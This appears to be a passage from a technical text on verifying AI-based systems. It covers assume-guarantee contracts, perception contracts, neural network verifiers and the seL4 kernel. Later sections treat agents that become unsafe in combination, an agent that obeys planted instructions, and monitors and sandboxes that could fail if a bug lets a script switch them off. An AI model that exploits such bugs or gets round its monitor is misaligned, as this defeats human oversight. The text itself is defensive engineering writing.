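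The designer then checks what guarantees each assumption. Perception guarantees the accurate estimate, the brakes guarantee the deceleration, and the operational domain guarantees the daylight, the visibility and the dry road. The designer can't control how other drivers behave, so the two assumptions about them stay in the final statement. But nothing guarantees a clean lens or sound brake pads. The designer has to add a maintenance schedule for the brakes and a program that detects dirt on the lens, or else include both conditions in the final statement. Writing the contracts down helps find gaps like these, even if nobody goes on to prove anything.

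In daylight, on a dry road, with 200 m of visibility, a clean lens and sound brakes, the car therefore does not hit the one ahead unless another driver cuts in or brakes harder than 8 m/s². If the supplier later changes the brakes, only the brake contract needs new evidence.

Two contracts fit together only if both use their terms in the same way. Zheng and colleagues want the interface to a learned component to specify units, coordinate systems, how long a value is valid, and what happens when the component has no reliable answer. For example, a camera behind the windscreen may sit two metres back from the front bumper. If perception measures the distance to the car ahead from the lens and the planner treats it as the distance from the bumper, every estimate is two metres too long and the one-metre error bound no longer holds.

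An error in one component always costs another component some freedom. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) has an example in which a supervisor sends a speed command u to a vehicle that follows it to within ±ε. To stay clear of an obstacle at distance d, the supervisor must keep to

u ≤ (d − d_s)/Δt − ε

where d_s is the distance to keep and Δt is the length of a time step. The vehicle also has to reach a speed of v_prog from time to time in order to make progress, which takes a command of at least v_prog + ε. The imprecision narrows the range of commands from both ends, and if ε is too large, no suitable command is left. The paper's method can also compute the contract for a missing component from the contract for the whole system and those of the parts already chosen.

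Without the assumption about visibility, the car could drive into fog. Suppose the true gap is 40 m but the network reports 65 m. The planner does not brake, because 65 m is above its threshold. The car ahead then brakes as hard as it can and stops after 39 m, which leaves our car 79 m to stop. It needs about 91 m, even if it reacts within half a second and does not accelerate in the meantime, so it crashes.

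Yet no component violated its contract. Perception's contract guaranteed nothing in fog, and the planner's contract assumed an accurate estimate, which the planner did not get. The brakes performed as specified once they received an order. The argument failed because perception's guarantee did not cover the planner's assumption, and an inspector who examined the three components separately would have found no fault. Restricting the operational domain to good visibility works only if something keeps the car inside that domain, such as a visibility sensor or a network that reports "unknown" instead of 65 m.

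### Circular assumptions

In the rule above, only one component depends on assumptions about the other. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) uses a rule of this form for a small rover that must never run out of power. The mission-planning component sends the rover back to the last charging station when the battery gets low. It sets the threshold using the steering component's guarantee that driving back never takes more energy than driving out did. The rover therefore has to turn round while the battery still holds at least as much energy as it has used since leaving the station.

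Two components often each assume what the other guarantees. Suppose the car's camera images blur above 35 m/s, so perception is accurate only if the car drives slower than that. Suppose also that the planner works out the car's speed from the same images, so it can keep the speed below 35 m/s only if perception is accurate. The contracts "if slow, then sharp" and "if sharp, then slow" don't prove that the car is slow and the images are sharp, because both are also true of a car going at 50 m/s with blurred images.

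The argument becomes legitimate if each guarantee depends only on what happened earlier. Divide time into short steps, and let the contracts be:

if the speed has been below 35 m/s up to step n, the estimates are accurate up to step n;

if the estimates have been accurate up to step n, the speed stays below 35 m/s up to step n + 1.

The car starts from rest, so the speed is low at step 0. The first contract makes the estimates accurate at step 0, the second keeps the speed low at step 1, and so on for every later step. Neither component can be the first to fail, because its assumption would still hold at that moment. For this to work, the planner must leave enough room below 35 m/s for any speed the car can gain in one step.

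To get this structure, Phan and colleagues fix the order in which the components run within each step. They also delay one of the signals by a step wherever two components use each other's outputs. Without the delay, each component's guarantee at step n could depend on the other's at step n, and the induction could not start.

Circular reasoning also fails for liveness properties, however the designer arranges the timing. Suppose two office agents are each certain to answer eventually if the other does. If each waits for the other to go first, neither ever answers, and both contracts are satisfied because both assumptions are false. The argument about the first failure does not apply because there is no moment at which an agent has definitely failed to answer "eventually".

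### Contracts for perception

Perception has the hardest contract in the table. Nobody can write down which patterns of pixels correspond to a gap of 50 m, so there is no specification to prove the network against. Păsăreanu and colleagues avoid this problem by asking what the rest of the system needs from the network.

Their case is TaxiNet, a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. TaxiNet takes a camera picture and estimates how far the aircraft is from the line and at what angle it is heading. The aircraft must not leave the taxiway. Păsăreanu and colleagues leave out the camera and the network altogether and describe only the controller and the aircraft's movement, as a machine with finitely many states. They first check that this machine is safe when every estimate is perfect, which exposes any mistakes in the controller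 itself. Then they allow arbitrary estimates and work backwards from the states in which the aircraft has left the taxiway. If some estimate would make such a state unavoidable, they forbid it in that situation. What is left is the *weakest assumption* A_w, the set of all sequences of estimates that keep the aircraft safe. If M₁ is the controller with the aircraft and M₂ is the camera with the network, then

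M₂ satisfies A_w if and only if M₁ ∥ M₂ satisfies P.

The assumption concerns sequences because a single wrong estimate near the centre line may do no harm if the next few are right.

The same question about the car shows how much the one-metre contract overstates the need. The planner brakes fully whenever e is at most d_safe + 1.5 m, so to prevent a collision it is enough that

if d ≤ d_safe + 0.5 m, then e ≤ d_safe + 1.5 m.

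An estimate of 60 m for a car that is really 10 m ahead meets this condition, because the planner would brake fully in either case. An estimate of 50 m for a car 200 m ahead also meets it, but would make our car brake hard on an open motorway, which is a different hazard. A weakest assumption excludes only the errors that would violate the property from which it was derived, so the designer needs a second property, and a second assumption, to rule out needless braking.

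Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that the camera and network satisfy A_w, so they propose checking it while the aircraft is moving. But A_w compares estimates with true positions, and the aircraft uses a network because it doesn't know its true position. They therefore derive a version that uses only the estimates. This version has to reject every sequence that might be unsafe, so it also rejects some that are harmless. They use the network's measured error rates to calculate how often a monitor checking this version would raise an alarm. An alarm is useful only if the aircraft can then do something safe, such as stop. The assumption can also serve as a list of requirements for training and testing the network.

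Other researchers start from the network's recorded errors. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes a *perception contract*, which gives a set of possible estimates for each true state. The set must include whatever the network actually returns, at least in part of the operational domain. Researchers have built such contracts from data for lane keeping and automatic landing, and proved that a car stays in its lane whichever of the possible estimates it receives. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) points out that these contracts are similar to weakest assumptions. The two approaches can be combined. If all the errors found in the data lie within what the weakest assumption allows, the argument is complete for conditions like those in the data.

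A contract can also state probabilities estimated from data. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images and counted how often it confused one position or heading with another. Of the 1,972 images in one of the three heading classes, it classified only 1,017 correctly. They then replaced the camera and network with a table of these frequencies and used a program called a probabilistic model checker to compute how likely the aircraft was to get more than 8 m from the centre line. They also calculated confidence intervals for the result, because the frequencies are estimates.

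The researchers state two assumptions, that the images are representative and that conditions do not change over time. Their model also treats errors as independent, drawing each one from the table regardless of the previous image. In that heading class, the network chose one wrong class 38 percent of the time. Three such errors in a row would have a probability of about 5 percent if they were independent, but if low sun caused the first, it will probably cause the next two as well. The run-time check that the researchers added, which 82 percent of images passed, has the same problem. If an image fails, the system takes another, and in fog the second image is likely to fail too. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) partly solves this problem by using separate tables for bright and dark conditions and analysing what happens when the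 light changes.

Readers of such figures should watch for two things. The first is how often the component runs. Zheng and colleagues mention bounds on perception error that researchers derive statistically and adapt to the state of the system. A bound that holds for 99 percent of images sounds reassuring, but at 20 images a second it allows an average of one failure every five seconds. The other is vacuity. *ScenicProver* defines the probability of satisfying a contract as the probability that A → G is true, so runs in which the assumption is false count as successes. A perception component that assumes clear weather would score well in a region where it always rains. (Probabilities for several contracts also have to be added up before they say anything about the whole car.)

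### Secure parts, insecure whole

The contracts so far concern what happens in a single run. Strict confidentiality, called *noninterference*, means that what an outsider can observe must not depend on any confidential input, so it concerns how several runs compare. Daryl McCullough showed in *Noninterference and the Composability of Security Properties* (1988) that two systems can each satisfy a natural version of noninterference for systems with random behaviour, while the system formed by connecting them does not.

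His counterexample has, roughly, two servers that handle confidential messages. At an agreed moment, each publishes whether the total number of confidential messages it has sent and received is odd or even. Each server also sends confidential messages at random, so either answer is possible whatever it has received, and an outsider learns nothing from either server alone. When the servers are connected, each sends its messages only to the other, but the first also receives confidential messages from elsewhere. A message between the servers adds one to both counts, while a message from elsewhere adds one only to the first server's count. If one server publishes "odd" and the other "even", the outsider knows that at least one confidential message has arrived from elsewhere.

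Each server was secure because a run with the opposite answer was always possible. Connecting the servers eliminated some of those runs, since the two counts could no longer vary independently. Losing runs cannot violate a safety property, which only requires that bad runs never happen, but it can violate noninterference, which also requires that certain runs remain possible. McCullough proposed a stricter property, *restrictiveness*, which still holds when systems are connected.

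This is another reason for the office agent to use information-flow labels rather than noninterference. Both servers' answers depend on confidential messages, so under the label rule both would be labeled "confidential" and neither server could publish anything. Servers that follow the rule can be combined safely because it forbids even answers that are harmless on their own.

### Agents that are safe only on their own

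Several papers from 2026 make a similar case about AI agents. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, describes a system by its capabilities and by rules that say which capabilities together produce a new one. A set of capabilities is safe if no sequence of rules leads from it to a forbidden capability. Spera proves that two safe sets can be unsafe when combined, and three capabilities are enough to show it. Let u₁ be access to confidential files, u₂ the ability to send mail outside the company, and f the ability to leak a file. The only rule is

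u₁ and u₂ together produce f.

An agent with only u₁ cannot leak anything, nor can an agent with only u₂, but the two together can. This could not happen if every rule required only one capability, because anything the two agents could reach together would be reachable by at least one of them alone.

Spera works for the California company Minerva CQ, and a provisional patent covers the method. He claims to have the first formal proof of this result for AI capabilities but concedes that it is "not a new mathematical observation". Logicians already knew the effect from systems of if-then rules, and security researchers have for decades studied attackers who combine harmless permissions.

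Spera also measured how common such rules are. Of 900 recorded runs from two public benchmarks for agents that use tools, 42.6 percent contained at least one step that needed several capabilities at once (95 percent confidence interval 39.4–45.8 percent). The figure includes all such joint dependencies, whether or not they are dangerous. In Spera's harmless example, a travel agent needs the customer's profile, the flights and the hotels before it can find the best price. An automatic rule found many of the dependencies, and Spera acknowledges that it may have counted too many or too few. Still, the figure makes it implausible that joint dependencies are rare enough for a designer to ignore.

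The remedy in Spera's model is to pool the capabilities of all the agents and compute everything they can reach together. His algorithm does this in time proportional to the size of the rule set. He also claims that it is computationally hard to tell whether a given combination is a minimal dangerous one. That conflicts with his own algorithm, which can check this by running once on the whole combination and once with each capability left out. The difficult part is writing down all the rules, since the analysis cannot find a leak that depends on a missing rule.

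*Runaway Reaction* (Zhou, Yang et al., 2026) found that add-on skills for agents can cause harm in combination even if each has passed a security check on its own.

Franco and Gershenson (2026) argue in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that no algorithm can predict for every agent whether it will run a program with a given dangerous effect. Their argument rests on the halting problem, which applies to agents that can run arbitrary programs: no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever stop. Limits on memory and running time make the prediction possible in principle, but the computation can take far too long to carry out.

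Franco and Gershenson give a simple example for groups of agents. One agent sends a certain number and stops. Another runs a dangerous program if it receives that number and otherwise does nothing. Each is safe on its own, but the pair is not. If the numbers differ, the pair is harmless, so there is also no list of approved agents such that a pair is safe exactly when both agents are on it. Franco and Gershenson see a resemblance to a recent hacking incident in which around 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a message board that one agent had opened without permission. They suggest that the behaviour spread through the messages, like an infection.

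Their title overstates what they prove, and they say they do not consider safe agents impossible to build. No algorithm can decide, for every possible agent, whether it is safe, but a designer needs a proof for only one system and can choose one that is easy to prove things about.

These examples do not refute assume-guarantee reasoning either. As Spera himself notes, that method proves a property of one fixed composition, and it requires the designer to examine what each part assumes about the others. The agent that waits for a number was "safe" only on the assumption that the number never arrives. A contract would state that assumption explicitly, and the check would fail as soon as the designer connected an agent that might send the number. The same happens with the two office agents. The one that sends mail leaks nothing if it receives only public data, but the one that reads confidential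 files does not guarantee to pass on only public data. The check therefore fails before either agent has run, and the designer knows that the connection must be filtered or removed. The results are therefore evidence against certifying agents, skills or tools one by one and then combining them without analysing the combination.

Analysing the combined components can take a lot of work. Franco and Gershenson construct groups in which each agent is small enough to check completely, but checking the group is as hard as checking a single agent can be in the worst case. Contracts avoid that work only if the designer has kept the connections between components simple enough for short contracts to describe.

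They also need a composition that stays fixed, which is a serious restriction for agents that install new skills while they work or exchange messages with other companies' agents. One option is to repeat the analysis before every change. Another is to make the guarantee depend on a component whose contract assumes nothing about the agents, and so has the form ⟨true⟩ M ⟨G⟩. For example, a mail gateway can block all data labelled "confidential" no matter how many agents are behind it, which skills they have installed, or what messages they have exchanged. Software that the agents cannot change must then ensure that every message reaches the gateway with the right labels.

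## Certifying a learned component

The car's contracts rely on a perception network whose estimate is always within a metre of the true gap. Tests can make that plausible. A proof is also conceivable, because a trained network is a fixed formula, and a program can reason about a formula that is far too long for anyone to read. Such a program, a *neural network verifier*, tries to prove statements of the form

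for every input x in X, the output f(x) is in Y,

where f is the network, X is a set of inputs and Y is a set of acceptable outputs. The property that researchers study most is *local robustness*. For this, X contains one recorded image and every image that differs from it by at most ε in each pixel value, and Y contains the outputs that give the image its correct class.

### Bounds on a tiny network

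For example, a network might have two inputs, x and y, both between 0 and 1. Its two hidden units compute ReLU(x − y) and ReLU(y − x), and its output is their sum. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output is therefore |x − y|, which is at most 1, but a verifier has to derive this from the layers.

The simplest method is *interval bound propagation*, which passes ranges of numbers through the network. Since x − y lies between −1 and 1, the first hidden unit lies between 0 and 1. The same is true of the second, so their sum is at most 2. This bound is correct but twice as high as necessary, because the method treats the hidden units as independent. They can't both be 1, since the first is 1 only when x = 1 and y = 0, and the second only when x = 0 and y = 1.

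Splitting the problem into two cases removes the error. If x ≥ y, the second unit is 0 and the first is at most 1, so the output is at most 1. If x < y, the first unit is 0 and the second is at most 1, so the same bound holds. These cases cover every input, so the output never exceeds 1.

A verifier can also keep track of how each unit depends on the inputs. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, describe a method of this kind called CROWN, which encloses each ReLU between straight lines. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2. Adding the bounds for the two units gives

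(x − y + 1)/2 + (y − x + 1)/2 = 1,

so x and y cancel and the bound is exact without any splitting. In larger networks the gaps between the lines and the true curve add up from layer to layer, and verifiers need both techniques.

A verifier is *sound* if it reports that a property holds only when it does. All three calculations above are sound. A verifier is *complete* if it always eventually finds a proof or a counterexample. Interval bounds alone are not complete. For the claim that the tiny network's output stays below 1.5, they give an upper bound of 2, so the verifier has to return "unknown". *Branch and bound* makes a method complete. The verifier computes bounds, splits any case in which they are too loose, and repeats until the bounds suffice everywhere or it finds a counterexample. For the claim that the output stays below 0.9, it will find the counterexample x = 1, y = 0.

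Complete verification can be slow. If n hidden units could each be on either side of zero, the verifier may have to check as many as 2ⁿ cases. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast on all of them. In practice every verifier has a time limit, and a complete verifier that reaches it also returns "unknown".

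### What verifiers could handle in 2026

Developers have compared their verifiers in an annual competition since 2020. Each question consists of a network, a set of inputs, a property and a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports 16 sets of questions in the main track. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports 24 sets, with 3,373 questions about 467 networks. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It answered 3,164 questions, or 94 percent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

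| Networks | Parameters in each | Inputs covered by a question | Answered by the winner | Of these, proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Points near the encoding of a sentence | 1,080 of 1,080 | 418 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Ranges of distance, angle and speed | 186 of 186 | 139 |
| Small vision transformers | About 70,000 | An image, each value changed by up to 1/255 | 123 of 200 | 123 |
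| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | An image with small changes | 36 of 45 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | An image with small changes | 177 of 200 | 139 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | An image with between one and all of its pixels changed | 18 of 18 | 18 |

The overall share is high partly because almost a third of the questions concern the tiny sentence classifiers, and it is 91 percent without those questions. Participants also choose the questions and often remove the easy ones, so the percentages are more useful for comparing verifiers than for predicting whether one will settle a particular designer's question.

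How hard a network is to verify depends less on its number of parameters than on how many hidden units could be on either side of zero for the inputs in X. If only one pixel can change, most units stay on one side, even in a network as large as VGG-16. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, are harder to verify because they multiply quantities that all depend on the input, and straight lines bound products only loosely. The transformers in the competition have only two or three layers and classify about 60 percent of their test images correctly.

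An answer may also be a counterexample, which means the property does not hold. No entrant proved any property of the traffic-sign classifiers, and all 36 of the winner's answers were counterexamples.

Developers can train a network to be easier to certify, but this lowers its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks that sort small photographs into ten classes. One network classified 83.5 percent of the test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved local robustness for 66.0 percent when each colour value could change by up to 2/255. For a similar network trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures were 57.2 and 35.5 percent. Across six such networks, 2,994 of 60,000 verification questions were still unresolved after 1,000 seconds each.

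### Randomized smoothing

A statistical method avoids the problem of size because it never looks inside the network. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter developed it in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). From a classifier f they build a new classifier g, which returns the class that f would choose most often if one added random noise to the image again and again. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ in each pixel value. Let p_A be the probability that f assigns a noisy copy of the image to the most likely class, A, and p_B the probability for the runner-up. Then g returns A for every image within a distance of

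R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

from the original. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and the distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values.

The formula holds because a small change δ to the image shifts the noisy copies only slightly, so their new distribution largely overlaps the old one. In the worst case, the share of copies classified as A falls from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − |δ|/σ). With two classes, A keeps its majority as long as |δ| is less than R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

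With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius is about 1.16. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this radius covers a complete change to one colour value of one pixel. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a typical photograph, it allows a change of only 0.003 in each, less than one of the 255 brightness steps. Cohen and colleagues certified 49 percent of test images at a radius of 0.5 on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

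Nobody can compute exactly how often a classifier gives its most likely answer under noise (p_A), so "Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing" estimates it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, with 99.9 percent confidence. Each certificate therefore has up to a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong, and a designer who certifies 1,000 images should allow for one false certificate. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the certified radius is only about 3.8σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. A larger σ increases this limit, but the noise soon hides what is in the image.

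The certificate also applies to g, not to the original network, so the car would have to run g. With 20 images a second and 1,000 noisy copies of each, it would run the network 20,000 times a second.

### Networks bounded by construction

Some properties follow from how a network is built, whatever it learns. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) places learned components on a scale from networks trained without any requirements to networks "verified by design".

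A network is *Lipschitz-bounded* with constant L if changing the input by a distance r changes each output by at most Lr. Suppose a classifier's highest score exceeds the next highest by m. Changing the input by r can narrow this lead by at most 2Lr, so the class stays the same as long as r is less than m/(2L). The designer bounds L by limiting how much each layer can stretch its input and multiplying these limits.

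The product is often far higher than the true constant. In the tiny network above, the first layer stretches distances by a factor of up to 2 and the second by up to √2, so the product is about 2.8, but the true constant is 1.4. The excess grows with the number of layers. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) adds that strict Lipschitz limits suit language models poorly, because they prevent a model from concentrating sharply on a few relevant words.

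The output of a *monotone* network never falls when an input rises. A network that estimates the car's braking distance from its speed, its load and the wetness of the road should behave this way, and it will if no weight is negative and every unit's response rises with its input. The designer can then find the highest estimate over a whole range of conditions by running the network once, at the highest speed, the heaviest load and the wettest road. But a network restricted in this way can't represent the tiny example, whose output falls when the smaller of its two inputs rises.

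*Output projection* replaces any output outside a permitted set with the nearest one inside it. The safe following distance assumed that our car accelerates at no more than 3 m/s². A final step that reduces any higher command to 3 m/s² keeps commands within this limit, and the designer has to trust only that step. Projection achieves much less for perception. Limiting distance estimates to 0–200 m excludes absurd values, but it doesn't correct an estimate of 65 m for a car 40 m ahead.

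*Grammar-constrained decoding* does something similar for language models. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token and chooses one. Before each choice, a conventional program sets the probability to zero for every token that could not lead to a text allowed by the grammar. If the model finishes before it reaches its length limit, the text always follows the grammar.

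For the office agent, the grammar could require that each tool call name an existing tool and that the recipient be an address in the company directory. The second rule prevents the agent from writing an outside address in that field. The grammar can also require the agent to classify each file as "public" or "confidential", but the agent may still choose the wrong label. If the grammar has no "unknown" option, the agent must choose one of the two even for a file it has not read.

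### ACAS Xu

The best-known case in neural network verification is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early prototype looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, and researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in a few megabytes. Each network takes the distance, direction and heading of the other aircraft and the speeds of both. It scores five options: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", which means that no turn is necessary. The system advises the option with the lowest score.

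Katz and colleagues wrote ten requirements for the networks and checked them with Reluplex, a verifier that extends a standard method for solving linear inequalities to ReLU units. One requirement was that the advice is never "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and flying towards ours. Reluplex proved this for 42 of the networks. It also found violations of other requirements, and some checks took days or remained unresolved. In the 2026 competition, three verifiers resolved all 186 checks on these networks, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. The network met the requirement being checked in 139 cases and violated it in 47.

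Each proof concerns the advice at a single moment, so none establishes that the aircraft avoid each other. Whether they collide depends on a sequence of advice, because the networks issue new advice after every turn, when the aircraft are in new positions. A left turn and a right turn may each be reasonable advice, but an aircraft that alternates between them flies more or less straight on.

Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed the whole loop in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe* (2022). They divided the possible states of the two aircraft into small cells and rounded each state to its cell before applying the networks. They then worked backwards from collisions to find the states from which the networks' advice led to one. If this search had always ended before the aircraft were far apart, it would have proved the rounded system safe. It did not, so they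 made the cells smaller until they found encounters in which the original networks, without rounding, also let the aircraft collide.

All their assumptions favoured the system. The sensors were perfect, the aircraft receiving the advice followed it instantly and exactly, and the other aircraft flew straight. The collisions therefore came from the advice itself. The result concerns a network version of an early prototype. The proofs from 2017 remain valid, but a proof about a network can support a claim about collisions only as part of an argument about the whole loop. The perception contracts described earlier are also meant to fit proofs about a network into such an argument.

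Verifiers can now analyse small control loops directly. One set of problems in the 2026 competition combines a controller, the equations of motion and a candidate safe set of states into a single network. The verifier checks whether the set is essentially an inductive invariant that excludes every unsafe state. Three verifiers solved all 12 problems, but the systems had only two to six state variables.

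### From the proof to the running program

Most verifiers reason about real numbers, but computers round the result of each operation. In the 32-bit arithmetic common in neural networks, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Two processors that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different outputs from the same network, which matters when an output is close to the limit. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard searched for such cases in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021) and found altered images that a network misclassified even though a complete verifier had declared the network robust to such changes.

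The competition's organisers face the same problem when they check counterexamples. They run the network on each one in a fixed software environment and give full points even if the output falls short of a violation by up to 0.0001. In a set of 50 questions about adaptive cruise control, the winner gave 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples. Two other verifiers found 17 counterexamples, and nobody lost points. So on at least one question, a proof and a counterexample both counted as correct, presumably because the counterexample worked only within the tolerance.

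A designer can leave a margin, for instance by proving an error of at most 0.9 m where the contract allows 1 m. Some verifiers also account for rounding. PyRAT's developers say it does so when it runs on an ordinary processor.

Verifiers also have bugs. Ladner and colleagues list at least one wrong answer or missing counterexample for eight of the 13 entrants. The winner had one, and NeuralSAT, in fourth place, had 94. Agate had 955, which its developer attributes partly to a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples.

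Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. But when a verifier reports that a property holds, the competition gives it the points unless another verifier finds a valid counterexample. A verifier called ACT reported "holds" for all 200 questions about vision transformers, of which the winner could prove only 123. ACT made ten errors on other questions, and the designers of the vision transformer set had already removed most questions with known counterexamples. The competition therefore provides almost no evidence on whether ACT's other 77 answers were correct. To catch such errors, another set of questions, on which the winner made its only error, includes networks with counterexamples that standard searches rarely find.

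The runner-up, Vibecheck, which Bak and a colleague created in two months with an AI coding assistant, made no errors. This is a good test result, but a proof checkable by a small independent program would be better evidence. Such proofs already exist for some conventional software, and the organisers want to require them eventually.

### Describing a pedestrian in pixels

Even a perfect verifier needs someone to define X and Y. The set of all images that contain a pedestrian is hard to define in pixels, and so is the set of all images that show a gap of 50 m. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) remarks that anyone who could define correctness that precisely would probably not need a neural network.

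Local robustness avoids this problem by starting from images that people have already labelled. But each proof covers only a tiny neighbourhood of one image, and a new picture from a moving car will almost never fall inside any of these neighbourhoods. The car could run the verifier on the new picture instead. This might show that small changes to the pixels would not alter the network's answer, but the answer could still be wrong, for example if the network mistakes a pedestrian for a statue.

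Describing physical changes is more realistic than describing pixel changes, but so far researchers have mostly handled only small physical changes. One set of questions in the competition covers whether a classifier still recognises an object in a room after the camera has moved, typically by about a hundredth of a millimetre.

Another set of questions is closer to real driving. Its designers trained a *generator*, a network that takes a distance and four numbers describing the surroundings and produces a picture of a vehicle at that distance. They connected it to a network that estimates the distance from the picture. A verifier can then check, over small ranges of these five numbers, that the estimate is close to the distance given to the generator. The winning verifier proved this for 8 of 21 questions, found counterexamples for 12 and left one open. The pictures are at most 64 pixels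 wide, and a proof covers only those that the generator can produce, so it does not cover a grey car in fog if the generator never learned to draw one. The generator therefore becomes part of the trusted base.

### How far verification reaches towards language models

The sentence classifiers are the closest the competition comes to language. One recognises when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. A separate language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the designers reduced to 30 before passing it to the classifier. The designers had programs rephrase each sentence in many ways, and the verifier checks every point in the smallest box that contains the resulting lists. The proof covers the classifier but not the language model, and a rephrasing that the programs didn't produce may lie outside the box.

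The first obstacle to certifying a complete language model is the number of possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* points out that a verifier that can only run the model and observe its output would, in the worst case, have to try them all. The alternative is to describe the input set X compactly and compute bounds through every layer, but this takes a great deal of memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give the example of a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 units, whose weights alone fill about 4 gigabytes. They halved the peak memory by dividing the calculation between two processors, but this version used interval bounds inside the divided parts, which loosened some bounds by almost 800 on a six-layer network. Another version left the bounds unchanged but saved only 34 to 39 percent of the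 peak memory.

Published results on language models therefore cover only parts of small models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) computes bounds on attention, the mechanism by which a model relates words to one another, in the first two of twelve layers in the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) proved bounds on how far the simplified networks that researchers use to interpret individual layers of a language model can deviate from the real layers when synonyms replace words in a sentence. They treated each layer separately because verifiers do not yet scale to the full model.

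More powerful verifiers would not make the models robust. When Ladner and Althoff replaced a single word with a synonym, GPT-2 predicted a different next token in 21 percent of cases. If the property being verified is that the prediction stays the same, even a perfect verifier would return a counterexample in each of those cases.

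## Verifying the conventional software that the constraints rest on

Since nobody can yet prove much about a complete language model or a driving network, the guarantees for the office agent and the car depend on conventional software. This includes the monitor that checks each command, the *sandbox* (an isolated environment in which the agent runs its scripts) and the operating system underneath. This software must be more trustworthy than the model it confines. If the agent obeys a planted instruction, the monitor blocks the email. But if a bug in the monitor lets one oddly formatted address through, every planted instruction that uses this format will succeed.

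Attackers will look for such bugs, and the agent might too. Most software is full of them, and according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), AI can now easily find and exploit them.

The most critical program is the *kernel*, the part of the operating system that fully controls the processor and memory. A script that exploits a kernel bug can switch the monitor off, even if someone has proved the monitor correct. Anderson wanted the security mechanism to be small enough to analyse completely, but the Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of code.

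### What the seL4 proof establishes

seL4 is a *microkernel*, a kernel reduced to the few functions that need full control of the machine. It allocates memory and processor time and passes messages between programs. File systems, network software and most device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs. Gerwin Klein and colleagues published the proof of its correctness in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009). As Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, recounts, the kernel had 8,700 lines of code in the language C, and the proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines. That is half a person-day for every line of the kernel.

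Klein and colleagues wrote a specification of what each request to the kernel should do and proved that

every run of the C code is a run that the specification allows.

This relation is called *refinement*. It rules out crashes and writes past the end of a block of memory, because the specification allows neither. Any safety property that holds for every run of the specification also holds for every run of the code. During the proof, the team found 144 defects in code they had already tested.

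A program running on seL4 can use an object, such as a region of memory or a channel to another program, only if it holds a *capability* for it. A capability is an unforgeable token that refers to the object and lists what the holder may do with it. The designer divides the system into partitions by choosing which capabilities each program gets. Later proofs established that a program can change data only if its capabilities permit it, and that information passes between partitions only through channels the designer has set up.

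The second of these results is a form of noninterference, which refinement does not preserve. Suppose the specification lets the kernel answer a request with either 0 or 1. An outsider learns nothing from the answer, since both are always possible. Code that always answers with a secret bit still follows the specification but reveals the bit. As with McCullough's two servers, the leak arises because some runs are no longer possible. In *seL4: From General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement* (2013), Toby Murray and colleagues therefore used a specification that leaves no such choices open.

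The designer can put the office agent and its scripts in one partition and the mail monitor in another. The agent's partition gets a channel to the monitor, and only the monitor's partition can use the network card, so no script can send mail without going through the monitor. In the car, the same separation prevents a faulty driving program from overwriting the braking program's memory.

### What the proof assumes and excludes

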